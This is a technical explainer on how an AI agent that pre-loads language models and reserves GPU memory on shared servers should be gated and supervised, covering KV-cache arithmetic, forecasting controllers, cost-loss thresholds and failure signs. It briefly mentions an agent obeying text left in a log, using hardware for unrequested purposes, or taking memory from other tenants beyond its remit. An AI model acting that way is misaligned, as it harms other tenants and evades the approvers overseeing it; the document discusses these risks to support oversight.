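# Oversight and approval gates for an AI system that loads models ahead of demand and reserves GPU memory on shared hardware

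## What it means to load models early and hold GPU memory

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs). A model can answer requests only while its weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model, are in GPU memory. This memory is expensive, so organisations share it among several teams or users, called tenants, who put their models and jobs on the same machines. The machines rarely have room for everything at once, so a controller, meaning any program that decides on scaling, must choose what to keep in memory at any given moment.

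Pre-scaling means loading a model, or adding replicas (further running copies of it), before demand arrives. Without it, the model loads when the first request arrives, and the sender has to wait, which can take minutes for a large model. Pre-scaling requires a hold, which is GPU memory that the controller keeps for work it only expects and that other work can't use. If the forecast is correct, the hold helps one tenant. The other tenants have less memory whether or not the forecast is correct, and the displacement cost is what they lose when their work is slowed, refused or stopped.

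The problem arises on both very small and very large installations. In *Does vllm support deploy multiple docker instance on one gpu*, a thread on a support forum for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, a person with one GPU could not start a second small model because the first had taken its share of the memory. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial providers that share clusters among many models, keep some of them active and start the rest on demand.

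In one example, two teams share a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Team A serves a 70-billion-parameter model on four of the GPUs, and batch jobs fill the other four. Team B's model is unused overnight and usually gets a burst of requests at 09:00. An AI agent runs the server, using a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. At 08:45, the agent proposes loading Team B's model onto Team A's GPUs.

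### Why the weights must be in GPU memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read all the model's weights again for each token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an Nvidia H100 handling a single request does about one arithmetic operation per byte it reads, but would need to do about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can answer.

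An H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 TB a second. Team A's weights put 35 GB on each of four GPUs, so one pass takes about 10 milliseconds and a 300-token answer about three seconds. The server's ordinary memory (host memory) is larger and cheaper, but the GPU reaches it over a much slower link, as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows in its comparison of memory types. If the GPU had to read the weights over that link at an assumed 50 GB a second, the same answer would take three and a half minutes. vLLM can leave part of a model in host memory, but its documentation warns that this needs a fast link, because those weights then travel to the GPU on every pass.

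A server can read the weights once for many requests, so it runs requests together in batches. Each request in the batch needs its own memory.

### What fills the memory

The weights are the easy part:

weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Team A's model has 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so it takes 140 GB. Team B's model has the same number of parameters but stores each in 8 bits, so it takes 70 GB.

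The rest goes mostly to the KV cache. For every token of the prompt and of the answer so far, each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, so that it need not compute them again for the next token. The amount per token is

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for key and value. The heads are parallel units within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores. Team A's model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes. That gives 327,680 bytes (0.33 MB) per token, the figure Singh derives for Llama-3-70B. A model's size is a poor predictor of this number. Llama-2-13B, an older design with less than a fifth of the parameters, needs 0.82 MB per token because it has 40 key-value heads.

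The formula closely matches figures from a running server. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compared it with vLLM's figure for a 36-layer model. The formula gives 144.00 KiB per token, and vLLM reported 143.98.

Team A's four GPUs have 320 GB in total, and its serving program may use 90% of that, or 288 GB. The model's weights take 140 GB, which leaves 148 GB for the KV cache. A request of 4,096 tokens takes 1.34 GB, so about 110 such requests fit at once. If Team B's weights take 70 GB of that space, the remaining 78 GB holds about 58 requests. Both counts are slightly high because the serving program also needs working space. Once Team B's requests arrive, they also share the 78 GB.

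Request number 59 has to wait. Liu and Hu (2026) point out in *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* that vLLM admits a new request only if enough cache is free, no matter how idle the processor is. Team A would notice nothing after the load if it had 50 requests in progress, but if it had 90, 32 of them would have to queue.

Counting requests can mislead because the memory each one needs depends heavily on its length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a cache of 245,088 tokens for a 14-billion-parameter model on one H100. By division, that cache holds 119 requests of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. These counts are planning figures, since nobody ran the server up to those limits. Team A could fit three requests of 128,000 tokens before the load and one after it. Very large models leave little spare memory from the start. In *Decode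 Token Parallelism* (2026), a 405-billion-parameter model on an eight-GPU machine takes 454 GiB and leaves 106 GiB for the cache, while 128 requests of 32,000 tokens would need 2,016 GiB.

### From the decision to the first answer

The startup delay is the time from the decision to start a replica until that replica can serve requests. It covers four steps.

1. Fetch the weights. If the files are not on the machine already, they have to come over the network. Liu and Hu give 14 to 140 GB for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.
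2. Load them. The program starts its processes, then reads the weights from disk into host memory and copies them from there to the GPUs, usually one block of numbers at a time.
3. Initialise. The program compiles the model's operations for the GPU and does a trial run to measure peak memory use. It gives what is left over to the KV cache, then records the sequences of GPU operations that it will replay for each token (engineers call this CUDA graph capture).
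4. Serve. Only now can the replica take a request.

Yuan and colleagues found that models under 10 billion parameters took about 50 seconds to start up, models near 70 billion took about 160 seconds, and those above 400 billion took about 300 seconds. A model that is already running starts answering in under a second. Liu and Hu put the startup delay at two to ten minutes on Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across a cluster.

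In *InstantInfer*, Yuan and colleagues trace the slow startup to a program that runs steps one after another when it could run them at the same time, and that moves the weights in pieces too small for the hardware to handle efficiently. The volume of data explains little of the delay. The faster of their two test clusters reads from storage at 50 GB a second, so 140 GB would arrive in about three seconds. Their rewritten startup was up to 7.2 times faster than that of the standard programs.

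Measurements differ on which step adds most to startup time. The same team found that vLLM spent 58 of 107 seconds setting up a 30-billion-parameter model and moving its weights. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, put weight loading at only 7 to 10% of the total and found that the CPU was the bottleneck for most of the start. Much of the gap comes from the test conditions, since Kabakibo and colleagues used smaller models, had the files already in host memory, and deliberately excluded network and container delays. In their tests, reusing cached compiled code also cut one step from 11 to 21 seconds down to 3 to 6. *Foundry* (2026) describes a setting in which direct transfers over a fast network load a trillion-parameter model in under two seconds, leaving graph capture as the main delay.

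So a startup delay measured on other hardware is only a rough guide, and whoever approves a hold should ask for a measurement from the server where the model will run. Starting at 08:45 allows fifteen minutes for loading, enough for even the longest delay in Liu and Hu's range. If the load takes three minutes, Team B's model sits idle for the other twelve.

### Reserved, allocated and in use

A GPU reported as "90% full" may have 90% of its memory reserved, allocated, or in use. Reserved memory is memory that a program has claimed from the device, so no other program can have it. Allocated memory is the part of the reserve that the program has assigned to a specific purpose, such as storing weights or the KV cache. Memory in use holds data that a request in progress needs.

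The three amounts can differ widely. At 03:00, with ten requests of 4,096 tokens running, Team A's program has reserved 288 GB and allocated practically all of it, yet the requests fill only 13 GB of the 148 GB cache. A tool that reads the device will show 90% both then and at the busiest moment of the day. This is normal for serving programs. *Tangram* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as giving the KV cache all the memory that remains once the model has loaded. A program can also hold memory that it has reserved but not allocated. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) notes that PyTorch, the software library under most of these systems, may keep memory that a program has released, which makes real use hard to see from outside.

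An agent can't always safely give idle memory to someone else, because some of it is reserved for a peak that has not come yet, and a utilisation chart will not show which. For example, vLLM sets aside working space for the longest stretch of prompt it may have to process in one step. In *Elastic KV Cache for LLM Serving*, Sivashanmugam (2026) tried reusing this space, which was about 3.1 GiB in the test and idle most of the time. When Sivashanmugam gave it permanently to the KV cache, the next large prompt crashed the program. Lending the space to the cache and taking it back before each large prompt worked.

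The distinction also matters for the 08:45 proposal, because Team A's program reserves 72 of the 80 GB on each GPU. That leaves 8 GB, and Team B's weights need 17.5 GB on each. According to vLLM's *gpu memory utilization* guide, a program fails to start if free memory is less than the share it requests. The default share was 0.9 in vLLM's earlier documentation and is now 0.92, and the setting does not account for other copies on the same GPU. Team A's program therefore has to release memory first, but it sets the size of its cache only at startup. *SwiftCache* (2026) presents a way for one model to lend cache memory to another while both run, but says most current serving programs, including vLLM, are not designed to do this.

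On a standard installation, the agent would have to restart Team A's model with about 0.68 of each GPU instead of 0.9. By the timings in *InstantInfer*, Team A would be without service for more than two and a half minutes, because there is no room to run a second copy during the restart. Team B's program also needs some cache of its own to start. A request for approval worded only as "load Team B's model" omits the restart, the interruption to Team A's service and the cache Team B needs.

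### What a controller can do

The actions at issue run, roughly, from mild to serious:

1. Load weights into free memory. No running work suffers, though the memory is no longer free for the next arrival.
2. Hold memory for expected work, with or without a model in it. Other tenants' new work may now find no room. Quotas can cap such a hold, and a lease ends it at a set time.
3. Add replicas. Each needs a full set of weights and its own cache, so a second copy of Team A's model would take 140 GB before it served anyone.
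4. Shrink another model's cache. Here the controller begins to take memory that another tenant already has. Team A goes from 110 requests to 58.
5. Evict a model. Its users have no service until it returns, and its return costs a full startup delay.
6. Stop a job. A batch job on the other four GPUs would lose whatever it had computed since it last saved its progress.
7. Rent more machines. No tenant loses memory, but the organisation spends money and the agent now acts beyond the server.

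The order depends on circumstances. Evicting a model that nobody has used for a week does less harm than shrinking the cache of a model at full load. The name of an action can also be misleading about its rank. The 08:45 proposal sounds like the first item, but it is at least the fourth and, for a few minutes, amounts to the fifth.

### Three kinds of controller

A fixed rule acts when a measurement crosses a threshold. Red Hat's *Automatically scale Distributed Inference with llm-d model deployments* documents one, still at the preview stage. By default, it treats a replica as saturated once 80% of its KV cache is in use or five requests are waiting. It adds a replica when the average spare capacity of unsaturated replicas falls too low, but not while another new one is still loading. The operator sets the minimum and maximum number of replicas. Such a rule responds only to current load,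 so it would start Team B's model after 09:00, when the queue had already formed. A timer set to 08:45, which is also a fixed rule, would do better.

A statistical forecaster predicts demand for the moment when a replica started now would be ready. Liu and Hu favour one that measures the flow of tokens every 15 seconds, smooths it and extends the current trend over the startup delay. It then adds a safety margin and divides by what one replica can handle. This method sharply reduced late answers in their tests. It would still miss Team B's burst, because a model with no traffic all night has no trend to extend. Predicting that burst requires a forecaster that takes the time of day into account.

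A language-model agent can use information that a formula can't. It might read in a calendar that Team B is away on Monday and skip the load, or learn from a message that a demonstration has moved to 08:30. It can also do much more than Liu and Hu's forecaster, which controls only the number of replicas and can do no worse than get that number wrong. An agent with administrator rights can take any of the seven actions above, and others that nobody anticipated. The timer is enough for a burst that comes at 09:00 every working day, so the reason to use an agent is to handle the days when the pattern breaks.

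## When acting ahead of demand pays

Loading a model early always uses memory, but it prevents a wait only if someone then requests the model. Researchers have measured both how much waiting early loading prevents and how much hardware it requires in the same experiments, which are mostly simulations. The case for loading early is strong when models start slowly and the size of demand is unpredictable, but much weaker when demand is regular enough for a fixed allocation.

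### What each part of a forecasting controller adds

Liu and Hu built their controller up one part at a time to see what each part contributed. They simulated traffic that resembled 3.5 billion requests to an Alibaba service, with load jumping from 5 to 15 requests a second. Each new replica took 180 seconds to start, and a request missed its target if its first token took more than two seconds. The baseline controller reacted to the current number of requests per second. They then added four factors in turn: token tracking in place of request counts, lookahead over the startup delay, a capped safety margin, and server state (queue length and how full the KV cache is).

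| Controller | Missed targets | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: counts requests and reacts | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| With token tracking | 20.9% | 4.8 |
| With lookahead as well | 1.44% | 9.9 |
| With a safety margin as well | 0.54% | 9.5 |
| With server state as well | 0.47% | 11.1 |
| Fixed allocation of eight replicas | 0.18% | 8.0 |

Token tracking helps because long prompts fill the cache. In a separate test, Liu and Hu held the rate at eight requests a second and raised the prompt length from 128 to 4,096 tokens. The 95th-percentile time to first token rose from 40 to 693 milliseconds. When they instead sent two and a half times as many short requests, it rose only from 55 to 95 milliseconds.

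Lookahead made the largest difference, a fourteenfold drop. The effect of server state is harder to judge because the version that included it also used a Kalman filter, a more complex forecasting method. With the filter but without server state, the controller missed 5.91% of targets, and results varied widely between runs.

The controllers that missed fewer targets also used far more hardware. Average replicas rose from 2.1 to 9.5 by the time Liu and Hu had added the margin, so some of the improvement comes from capacity that any controller could have supplied. A fixed allocation of eight replicas did better than every forecasting version, with 1.5 fewer replicas than the version with the margin. Liu and Hu chose eight after seeing the traffic, which no operator can do, and they attribute the extra 1.5 replicas to not knowing the load in advance. For loads that repeat every day, which a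 team can roughly predict, they recommend a fixed allocation.

In Liu and Hu's setup, one replica produces 500 tokens a second and the average answer has 244, so a replica can handle about two requests a second. The peak of 15 requests a second needs 7.3 replicas, which is why eight were enough. The baseline was set as if a replica could handle eight requests a second, so part of the first drop, from 52.5% to 20.9%, may come from correcting a bad threshold. Liu and Hu did try neighbouring thresholds, but no reactive setting got misses low without costing nearly as much as a generous fixed allocation.

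Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, found a similar trade-off between hardware use and response times on real GPUs. A controller that tried to meet response-time targets missed them in 7 of 127 control periods. One that ignored response times ran fewer replicas but missed the targets in 27 of 128.

Liu and Hu also tested the timing on real hardware, using a 7-billion-parameter model, one to four replicas and an artificial startup delay of 60 seconds. Load rose from 5 to 15 requests a second and fell back within five minutes. The reactive controller ordered a replica at 90 seconds, once more than five requests were queuing. The replica was ready at 150 seconds, 45 seconds into the overload. The forecasting controller detected the rise at 45 seconds and had its replica ready at 105. Missed targets fell from 63.5%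 with the reactive controller to 3.7% with the forecasting one. The test confirms the value of starting early but not the whole method, because it was small, covered one model and used a controller that tracked active requests rather than tokens.

Lookahead needs only a rough estimate of the startup delay. In a further simulation, misses stayed near zero for delays from 30 to 600 seconds, and Liu and Hu conclude that a cautious upper bound is enough. A simple model from Kabakibo and colleagues, which predicts vLLM's startup time from the hardware and the model's configuration, can be used to estimate one. On a shared server, however, overestimating the delay deprives other tenants of memory for every extra minute of lead.

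### Forecasting from the time of day

Liu and Hu's forecaster works only once load has begun to rise. Lou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WarmServe*, forecast from the time of day instead. They divide the day into five-minute windows and predict the peak number of simultaneous requests in each:

predicted peak = average peak in the same window over the past seven days + correction

The correction is a weighted average of how far each of the last ten windows departed from its own seven-day average, so a day that starts busier than usual raises the forecasts for the hours that follow. Anyone copying the method should check the weights, because Lou and colleagues write that recent windows count most, but their printed formula gives the oldest window the largest weight.

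Suppose Team B sends 42 simultaneous requests at 09:00 every working day and none at weekends. The seven-day average is 30, so this method predicts 30 every morning, including Saturday. The correction can't help, because Team B's model is idle every night, so the preceding windows match their averages exactly. A separate average for each weekday would solve the problem without an agent.

The predicted peaks were off by an average of 7.3% on a trace of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Lou and colleagues use the forecasts to load the weights of several models onto the same GPU before any of them is serving requests. When requests arrive for one of these models, the system evicts the others and gives that model the whole GPU. A single hold can cover several possible bursts, but not all at once. If a model spread over four GPUs becomes active, every other model with weights on any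 of those GPUs is evicted.

Lou and colleagues tested WarmServe, a system that loads models ahead of demand, on 16 GPUs with four models. A 70-billion-parameter model produced its first token in 0.67 seconds when its weights were already on the GPUs, compared with 40.29 seconds when they had to be loaded from host memory. Under mixed load, the waiting time that 99% of requests stayed within was up to 50.8 times shorter than in a system that starts models on demand, but only 1.5 times shorter in the least favourable setting. WarmServe also handled up to 2.5 times as many requests as a system that keeps all its models permanently on shared GPUs.

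The sharing matters most when memory is short. In a simulation of 512 GPUs, a controller that used the same forecasts to start ordinary replicas did as well as WarmServe at light load. At the heaviest load, its 99th-percentile wait was 4.42 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for WarmServe.

WarmServe takes little from running models, because it puts the waiting weights on idle GPUs or on GPUs whose model is about to shut down and receives no new requests. In the second case it keeps back some cache for the requests still in progress, using the larger of two estimates:

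cache kept back = max(total cache × requests in progress ÷ maximum batch, cache in use + total cache ÷ maximum batch)

Team A has a cache of 148 GB and room for about 110 requests. With ten requests in progress, the formula keeps back about 15 GB and frees 133 GB, enough for Team B's 70 GB of weights. With 90 in progress, it frees only 26 GB. If the running requests need more memory, WarmServe evicts the waiting weights. But Team A's model is not about to shut down at 08:45, and its morning traffic has yet to arrive. The agent's proposal would take memory from a model in full service. Lou and colleagues avoided doing that, so their gains are not evidence for the proposal.

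### Why a small average error says little about surges

A forecaster could be off by 7% in 287 of a day's 288 five-minute windows and miss a fivefold surge in the other. Its error in that window would be 80%, but its average error for the day would be 7.3%, the same as WarmServe's. Predicting the surge to within 7% would lower the average only to 7.0%. An approver therefore can't judge from the average error whether the forecaster catches the events that matter most. The number of surges it missed, out of the total, would be more useful.

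Surges can also be too fast for any forecast of this kind. Lou and colleagues cite production traffic that rose fivefold within two seconds, far shorter than any ordinary startup delay. Only capacity already in place can absorb such a rise. In their tests, the model the system needed was already on a GPU every time under light load, but only 82% of the time under heavy load. Results were somewhat weaker on a second Azure trace, which consisted of coding requests, had less traffic and was harder to predict.

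Past burstiness is a poor guide too. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day trace of Azure OpenAI services in which the burstiness of arrivals changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. Their queueing model assumes steadier arrivals, and they warn that it underestimates waiting times when requests come in bursts.

### Savings across a large fleet

In Liu and Hu's simulation, forecasting used more hardware than reacting did. In *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on traffic from Microsoft Office 365, which sends over ten million requests a day. Their controller, SageServe, manages several models across three regions.

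Every hour, SageServe forecasts the tokens per second each model will need to process in each region. It uses ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its past values, and adds a buffer to the highest value forecast for the next hour. An optimiser then finds the cheapest way to change the number of model copies to cover this total, counting the GPU time lost while models load. Work that can wait for hours, such as summarising a document archive, stays in a queue until a model has room. The company can lease spare copies to outside customers and take them back in about a minute.

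The forecast sets a target for the hour, and Jaiswal and colleagues tried three rules for reaching it:

- Move to the target at once.
- Add copies only when memory use passes 70%, and stop at the target.
- Do the same, but go past the target if load in the last 20 minutes of the hour is at least five times the forecast.

In a simulated peak day for a 70-billion-parameter model, a purely reactive controller used 302 instance-hours (an instance-hour is one copy of the model running for one hour). The three rules used 227, 248 and 233, which is 18 to 25% less. Changing the number of copies immediately saved the most instance-hours but slowed some requests, because it also removed copies as soon as the forecast fell.

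Microsoft's results differ from Liu and Hu's largely because the two compared forecasting with different reactive controllers. Liu and Hu's ran about two replicas when eight were needed, while Microsoft's added replicas in response to brief bursts and soon no longer needed them. Forecasting saves hardware if the current scaling rule overreacts and uses more if that rule leaves users waiting, so an operator has to compare forecasting with the rule already in use.

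The money saved is less certain than the hours saved. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate savings of up to $2 million a month. At the price they quote, $98.32 an hour, the 75 instance-hours saved on that peak day are worth about $7,400, or $220,000 over a month of such days. Even if all four models in the study saved as much, the total would be below $0.9 million.

Another test multiplied the load by eight at random moments. Even then, the two rules that stop at the target did not exceed it, and memory use stayed high. The rule that may exceed the target recovered sooner. A controller that must handle surges therefore needs permission to take more memory than its forecast called for, which is the permission other tenants have most reason to worry about.

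### Swapping models in quickly instead of holding memory

A model that can start in seconds doesn't need GPU memory reserved for it. *Engine-Agnostic Model Hot-Swapping for Cost-Effective LLM Inference* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes SwapServeLLM, a system built on this idea. SwapServeLLM starts each model once, copies the GPU state into host memory and freezes the program. When a request arrives, it frees enough GPU memory, copies the saved state back and resumes the program. This skips compilation and graph capture, which took 64 of the 82 seconds vLLM needed to initialise a 14-billion-parameter model, while loading the weights took only 5 seconds.

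On an H100, bringing a model back took 5.5 to 7.5 seconds. Stoyanov and colleagues report normal vLLM cold starts of 1 minute 41 seconds to 2 minutes 53 seconds, and a speedup of 18 to 31 times. They also report a cold start of 87 seconds for one of the same models, which would put its speedup between 11 and 16 times. With either figure, the wait drops from more than a minute to less than 8 seconds. The time to bring a model back depends mainly on how much GPU memory the program occupies, which was 72 to 73 GB in these tests. Team B's weights take 70 GB, so a similar time is plausible, but the tests used a single GPU and Team B's model would be spread over four.

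*JointServe* (2026) reports that copying a 7-billion-parameter model from host memory takes 0.63 seconds over a 24 GB/s link, against 67.76 seconds for a full reload. Copying time grows in proportion to the model's size, and a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, like Team A's, could not fit in the 72 GB that the test allowed. JointServe therefore keeps 23 of that model's layers on the GPU and loads the later ones while the GPU computes the first ones, which still holds 42 GB of GPU memory, though less than the whole model would need.

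Swapping still takes memory from someone. SwapServeLLM removes the model with the shortest queue or, if queues are equal, the one that has gone unused longest. *Talaria* (2026) points out that freeing GPU memory for one model can destroy cached data that another would have reused, which the server then has to recompute. Unlike a hold, swapping causes this loss only when a request has arrived, so other tenants never lose memory to a wrong forecast. The drawback for Team B would be a wait of several seconds at 09:00.

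### The probability that justifies a hold

Weather forecasters have long dealt with the same kind of choice, in which a precaution has a cost whether or not the bad event happens. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* uses the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

The precaution here is the hold. It costs the holding cost plus the displacement cost whether or not the burst comes. Without the hold, the organisation pays for a cold start, but only if the burst comes, so the expected cost is the probability of the burst times the cost of a cold start. The hold pays when

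probability of the burst > (holding cost + displacement cost) ÷ cost of a cold start

We can apply this to the 08:45 proposal by assuming that an 80 GB GPU costs $3 an hour and that a cold start takes 160 seconds, the time Yuan and colleagues measured for models of about this size. Holding 70 GB for an hour then costs 70 ÷ 80 × $3, or $2.63. This price represents the value of other work the memory could do, so it applies even if the organisation has already paid for the server. If five people whose time costs $45 an hour each wait for the model to load, the cold start costs $10.

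With these figures and no displacement cost, the threshold is 2.63 ÷ 10, or 0.26. If the restart and the smaller cache cost Team A $4 in interrupted and delayed requests, the threshold rises to 6.63 ÷ 10, or 0.66.

If the agent puts the chance of a burst at 50%, the hold prevents an expected loss of $5. That is more than the hold costs if Team A's loss is left out ($2.63), but less than it costs if that loss is counted ($6.63). Team B would gain from the load, but the organisation as a whole would lose $1.63 on average. An agent whose instructions mention only Team B's waiting time would make this mistake every morning, even with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

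The threshold is sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumption | Cost of the hold | Cost of a cold start | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's loss left out | $2.63 | $10 | 0.26 |
| Team A's loss counted | $6.63 | $10 | 0.66 |
| As above, but 15 people wait instead of five | $6.63 | $30 | 0.22 |
| As above, with five people, but a late start would also cost Team A $4 | $6.63 | $14 | 0.47 |
| As above, with no loss to Team A from a late start, but swapping cuts the wait to 7.5 seconds | $6.63 | $0.47 | above 1 |

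If the threshold is above 1, no forecast can justify the hold. The main calculation assumes that Team B's model would find free memory elsewhere at 09:00. If the model would have to displace Team A at that time instead, a late start would also hurt Team A, and the 50% forecast would be just high enough to justify the hold. Whoever approves the hold should therefore ask where the model would go without one.

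The probability of a burst is the hardest input to get. Liu and Hu's forecaster outputs a replica count and WarmServe's outputs a request count, but neither gives that probability. The simplest estimate is the share of comparable past mornings that had a burst. A language model can write "50%" without any such basis, so its 50% forecasts are trustworthy only if bursts have followed about half of the earlier ones.

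### What a better forecast is worth

The same costs show how much an agent could save over a timer. Weather services score a forecast by its total expense over many days, as CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, explains. Each correct warning and each false alarm costs one precaution, and each miss costs the full loss. For holds, this becomes

total cost = (correct holds + needless holds) × cost of a hold + missed bursts × cost of a cold start

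Suppose a month has 20 working days, a hold costs $6.63, and a cold start costs $10. If Team B's burst comes on 19 of those days, a timer that loads the model every morning costs $133, and never loading it early costs $190. An agent that predicted every morning correctly would cost $126, which is $7 a month less than the timer.

The agent can save more when the burst is uncertain. With a burst on 10 of the 20 mornings, never loading early costs $100 and a perfect agent costs $66. A more realistic agent might load early for eight of the ten bursts and hold memory needlessly on three other mornings. It would cost $93, again saving only $7.

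According to CAWCR, a forecast is worth most when the event's frequency is close to the cost-loss ratio, which is about two-thirds here. With bursts on 13 of 20 mornings, the task would cost $86 with a perfect agent and $130 under the better of the two fixed policies, never loading early. The agent could therefore save at most about $44 a month on this task, and running and supervising it has to cost less than that. Savings can be larger in a fleet like Microsoft's, where better forecasts for a single model saved up to 75 instance-hours in a day.

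## How autonomous reservation goes wrong, and the signs

How much supervision an agent needs depends on what can go wrong and how soon anyone would notice. Most of the failures below can affect any controller that acts ahead of demand, even a timer. A language model can also confuse two systems with similar names, obey text that someone left in a log, or use the hardware for something nobody requested.

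### The forecast is wrong and memory sits idle

If Team B takes a day off without telling anyone, a timer still loads its model at 08:45, and 70 GB of GPU memory sits idle until something releases it. No alarm goes off, because the load succeeded.

Safety margins can waste memory even when the forecast is roughly right. Liu and Hu add 1.5 times the forecaster's estimated error to each forecast. With some forecasting methods, this estimate grows as the forecast extends further ahead, which would give slow-starting models excessively large margins. Liu and Hu therefore cap the error estimate at 80% of the forecast. Even with the cap, the margin can reach 1.2 times the forecast, so a controller may order capacity for 22 requests a second when the forecast is ten.

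Deciding when to release a model's memory is just as hard. According to *Tangram*, the gaps between requests for the same model vary too much for any fixed holding time to work well. Releasing the memory too early causes cold starts, while holding it too long wastes memory.

The most direct sign is the share of held gigabyte-hours in which the model was serving requests. This share stays below 100% even with perfect forecasts. If Team B's model is held from 08:45 to 09:45 and starts serving requests at 09:00, the share is at most 75%. If it is held every morning but bursts come on only half of them, the maximum drops to 37.5%.

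A single reading can't reveal this failure, so memory use has to be measured at peak load as well as in quiet hours. *MOLT* (2026) describes an H100 running a 24-billion-parameter model with 20 to 31 GiB unused. Under heavier load, the same model's KV cache needed 51 GiB, about twice what the GPU had available.

The first person to notice is usually someone whose batch job can't start for lack of memory. Team B has no reason to complain.

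### The hold slows a neighbour down

A hold can also take memory that another model's KV cache needs. *PhOSv1* (Sun, Wei and Chen, 2026) measured this with "sleeping" models, which a server starts in advance and then pauses so that they can resume quickly. Each one keeps compiled code and driver data on the GPU even when its weights are elsewhere. Twenty-four of them took about 27 GB of an 80 GB GPU. As the memory held by sleeping models grew from 0 to 16 GB, the one active model slowed by 54%, from 747 to 341 tokens a second.

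The drop is so steep because that model had little spare memory. It has 27 billion parameters, so at 16 bits its weights would take 54 GB and leave at most 26 GB for the cache. Team A would lose a smaller share, 70 of 148 GB. Much of the overhead of sleeping models is also avoidable. Sun and colleagues cut it by 98.1% by letting 23 models share their common parts.

When a cache is full, the queue grows but the number of running requests barely changes. In a *LoomKV* (2026) test, raising the limit on admitted requests from 12 to 16 added an average of 2.9 waiting requests but only 0.8 running ones. Requests can also stall partway through, because each new token of an answer takes more cache. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) reports that existing systems leave a large fraction of requests stalled for minutes when long answers exhaust the memory. After the 08:45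 load, Team A has room for 58 requests of 4,096 tokens. If they all grow to 8,192 tokens, only 29 fit.

Response times show the damage late. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving*, point out that a server can record the time to first token only once that token exists, so the figure rises after requests have already begun to wait. Queue length reacts sooner but doesn't allow comparison between workloads. In one of their tests, two workloads had about 41 and 42 requests running or waiting, yet one was missing its response target and the other was healthy. They propose this measure instead:

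service share = (a × prompt tokens per second + answer tokens per second) ÷ (running requests + b × waiting requests)

The weight a is usually below 1, because the processor handles many prompt tokens at once, and b is usually above 1, because waiting requests are using up their allowed time. Dividing the result by the lowest share at which the model still meets its target gives a score that can be compared across models. A score below 1 means the model is getting too little service.

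Suppose Team A has 90 requests running, each receiving 20 answer tokens a second. Ignoring prompt tokens, its service share is 20. If the hold leaves 58 running and 32 waiting, and b is 1.5, the share falls to 1,160 ÷ 106, or about 11. Anyone watching the share would see the harm before it appeared in the response times.

Team A's users notice the problem first. The agent's chart shows an improvement because Team B's requests no longer wait. Even Team A's chart can mislead if it covers only completed requests, as Liu and Hu's main measure does. They also report a stricter failure rate that includes dropped and unfinished requests, which is safer to watch on a shared server.

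### Loading and evicting alternate

If two models don't fit in memory together and both receive occasional requests, a controller may keep evicting each to make room for the other. The time lost is easy to estimate:

share of time spent loading = loads per hour × startup delay in seconds ÷ 3,600

If each model takes 160 seconds to start, six loads an hour take up 27% of each hour and twelve take up 53%. With the 7.5-second swaps described earlier, six loads would take up about 1%.

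*Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers* (2026) describes one such exchange. The test interrupted a model partway through a 7,000-token answer, copied its cache to host memory and unloaded the model. A second model then ran for 500 tokens before the first was reloaded from disk and finished its answer. Every switch adds this overhead, however little work the second model does. The test represents a worst case because it fully unloaded each model and reloaded the first from disk.

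Trying to be fair can increase the time spent reloading evicted data. *Harvest* (2026) found that giving requests frequent turns moved more cached data in and out of memory, until fetching evicted data could take longer than the computation. That result concerns cached data, but an agent that alternates between two teams' models to treat them equally could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

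Two signs of this problem are a high number of loads per hour and a high share of loaded models that the controller evicts before they have served any requests. Hardware charts don't help, since they show only that the memory is full and the links are busy. Users of both models notice first, because both get slower.

Conventional autoscalers reduce such switching with a delay or a gap between thresholds. Liu and Hu's controllers wait 300 seconds before removing capacity. Zhang and colleagues' method takes capacity only from models well above their healthy level, gives it only to models well below theirs, and leaves the rest unchanged. A language-model agent that makes each decision from scratch has neither safeguard unless someone adds them.

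### The forecast learns from its own effects

A forecaster learns from recorded demand, and the record depends on what the controller made available. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) states the problem for holiday lettings:

recorded bookings ≤ the smaller of demand and supply

A server that can run 58 requests at once never records more than 58 running, however many are sent, so that count doesn't show how far demand exceeds capacity.

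Suppose Team A needs to run 90 requests at once every morning, but a new daily hold limits it to 58. A forecaster that averages the past seven days' peaks, and counts only running requests, predicts a peak of 85 after one day, 76 after three and 58 after seven. By then, Team A's predicted need equals what the hold has left it, so the hold seems harmless.

Hotels use statistical methods to estimate the demand they turned away. A server's operator can log refused, queued and cancelled requests, but the logs miss requests that users never made. *ERA* (2017), a proposed system for allocating cloud resources, includes the case of users who don't submit a job because they expect a refusal. Only those users know about this missing demand, so the operator has to ask them.

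The opposite error can also occur, where the forecaster looks accurate because of its own holds. If software routes requests to whichever model is already loaded, or people choose the one that answers immediately, loading a model early creates some of the traffic that the forecast predicted. Skipping the hold on a few randomly chosen mornings would test this. If Team B sends as many requests on those mornings as on others, the demand is real.

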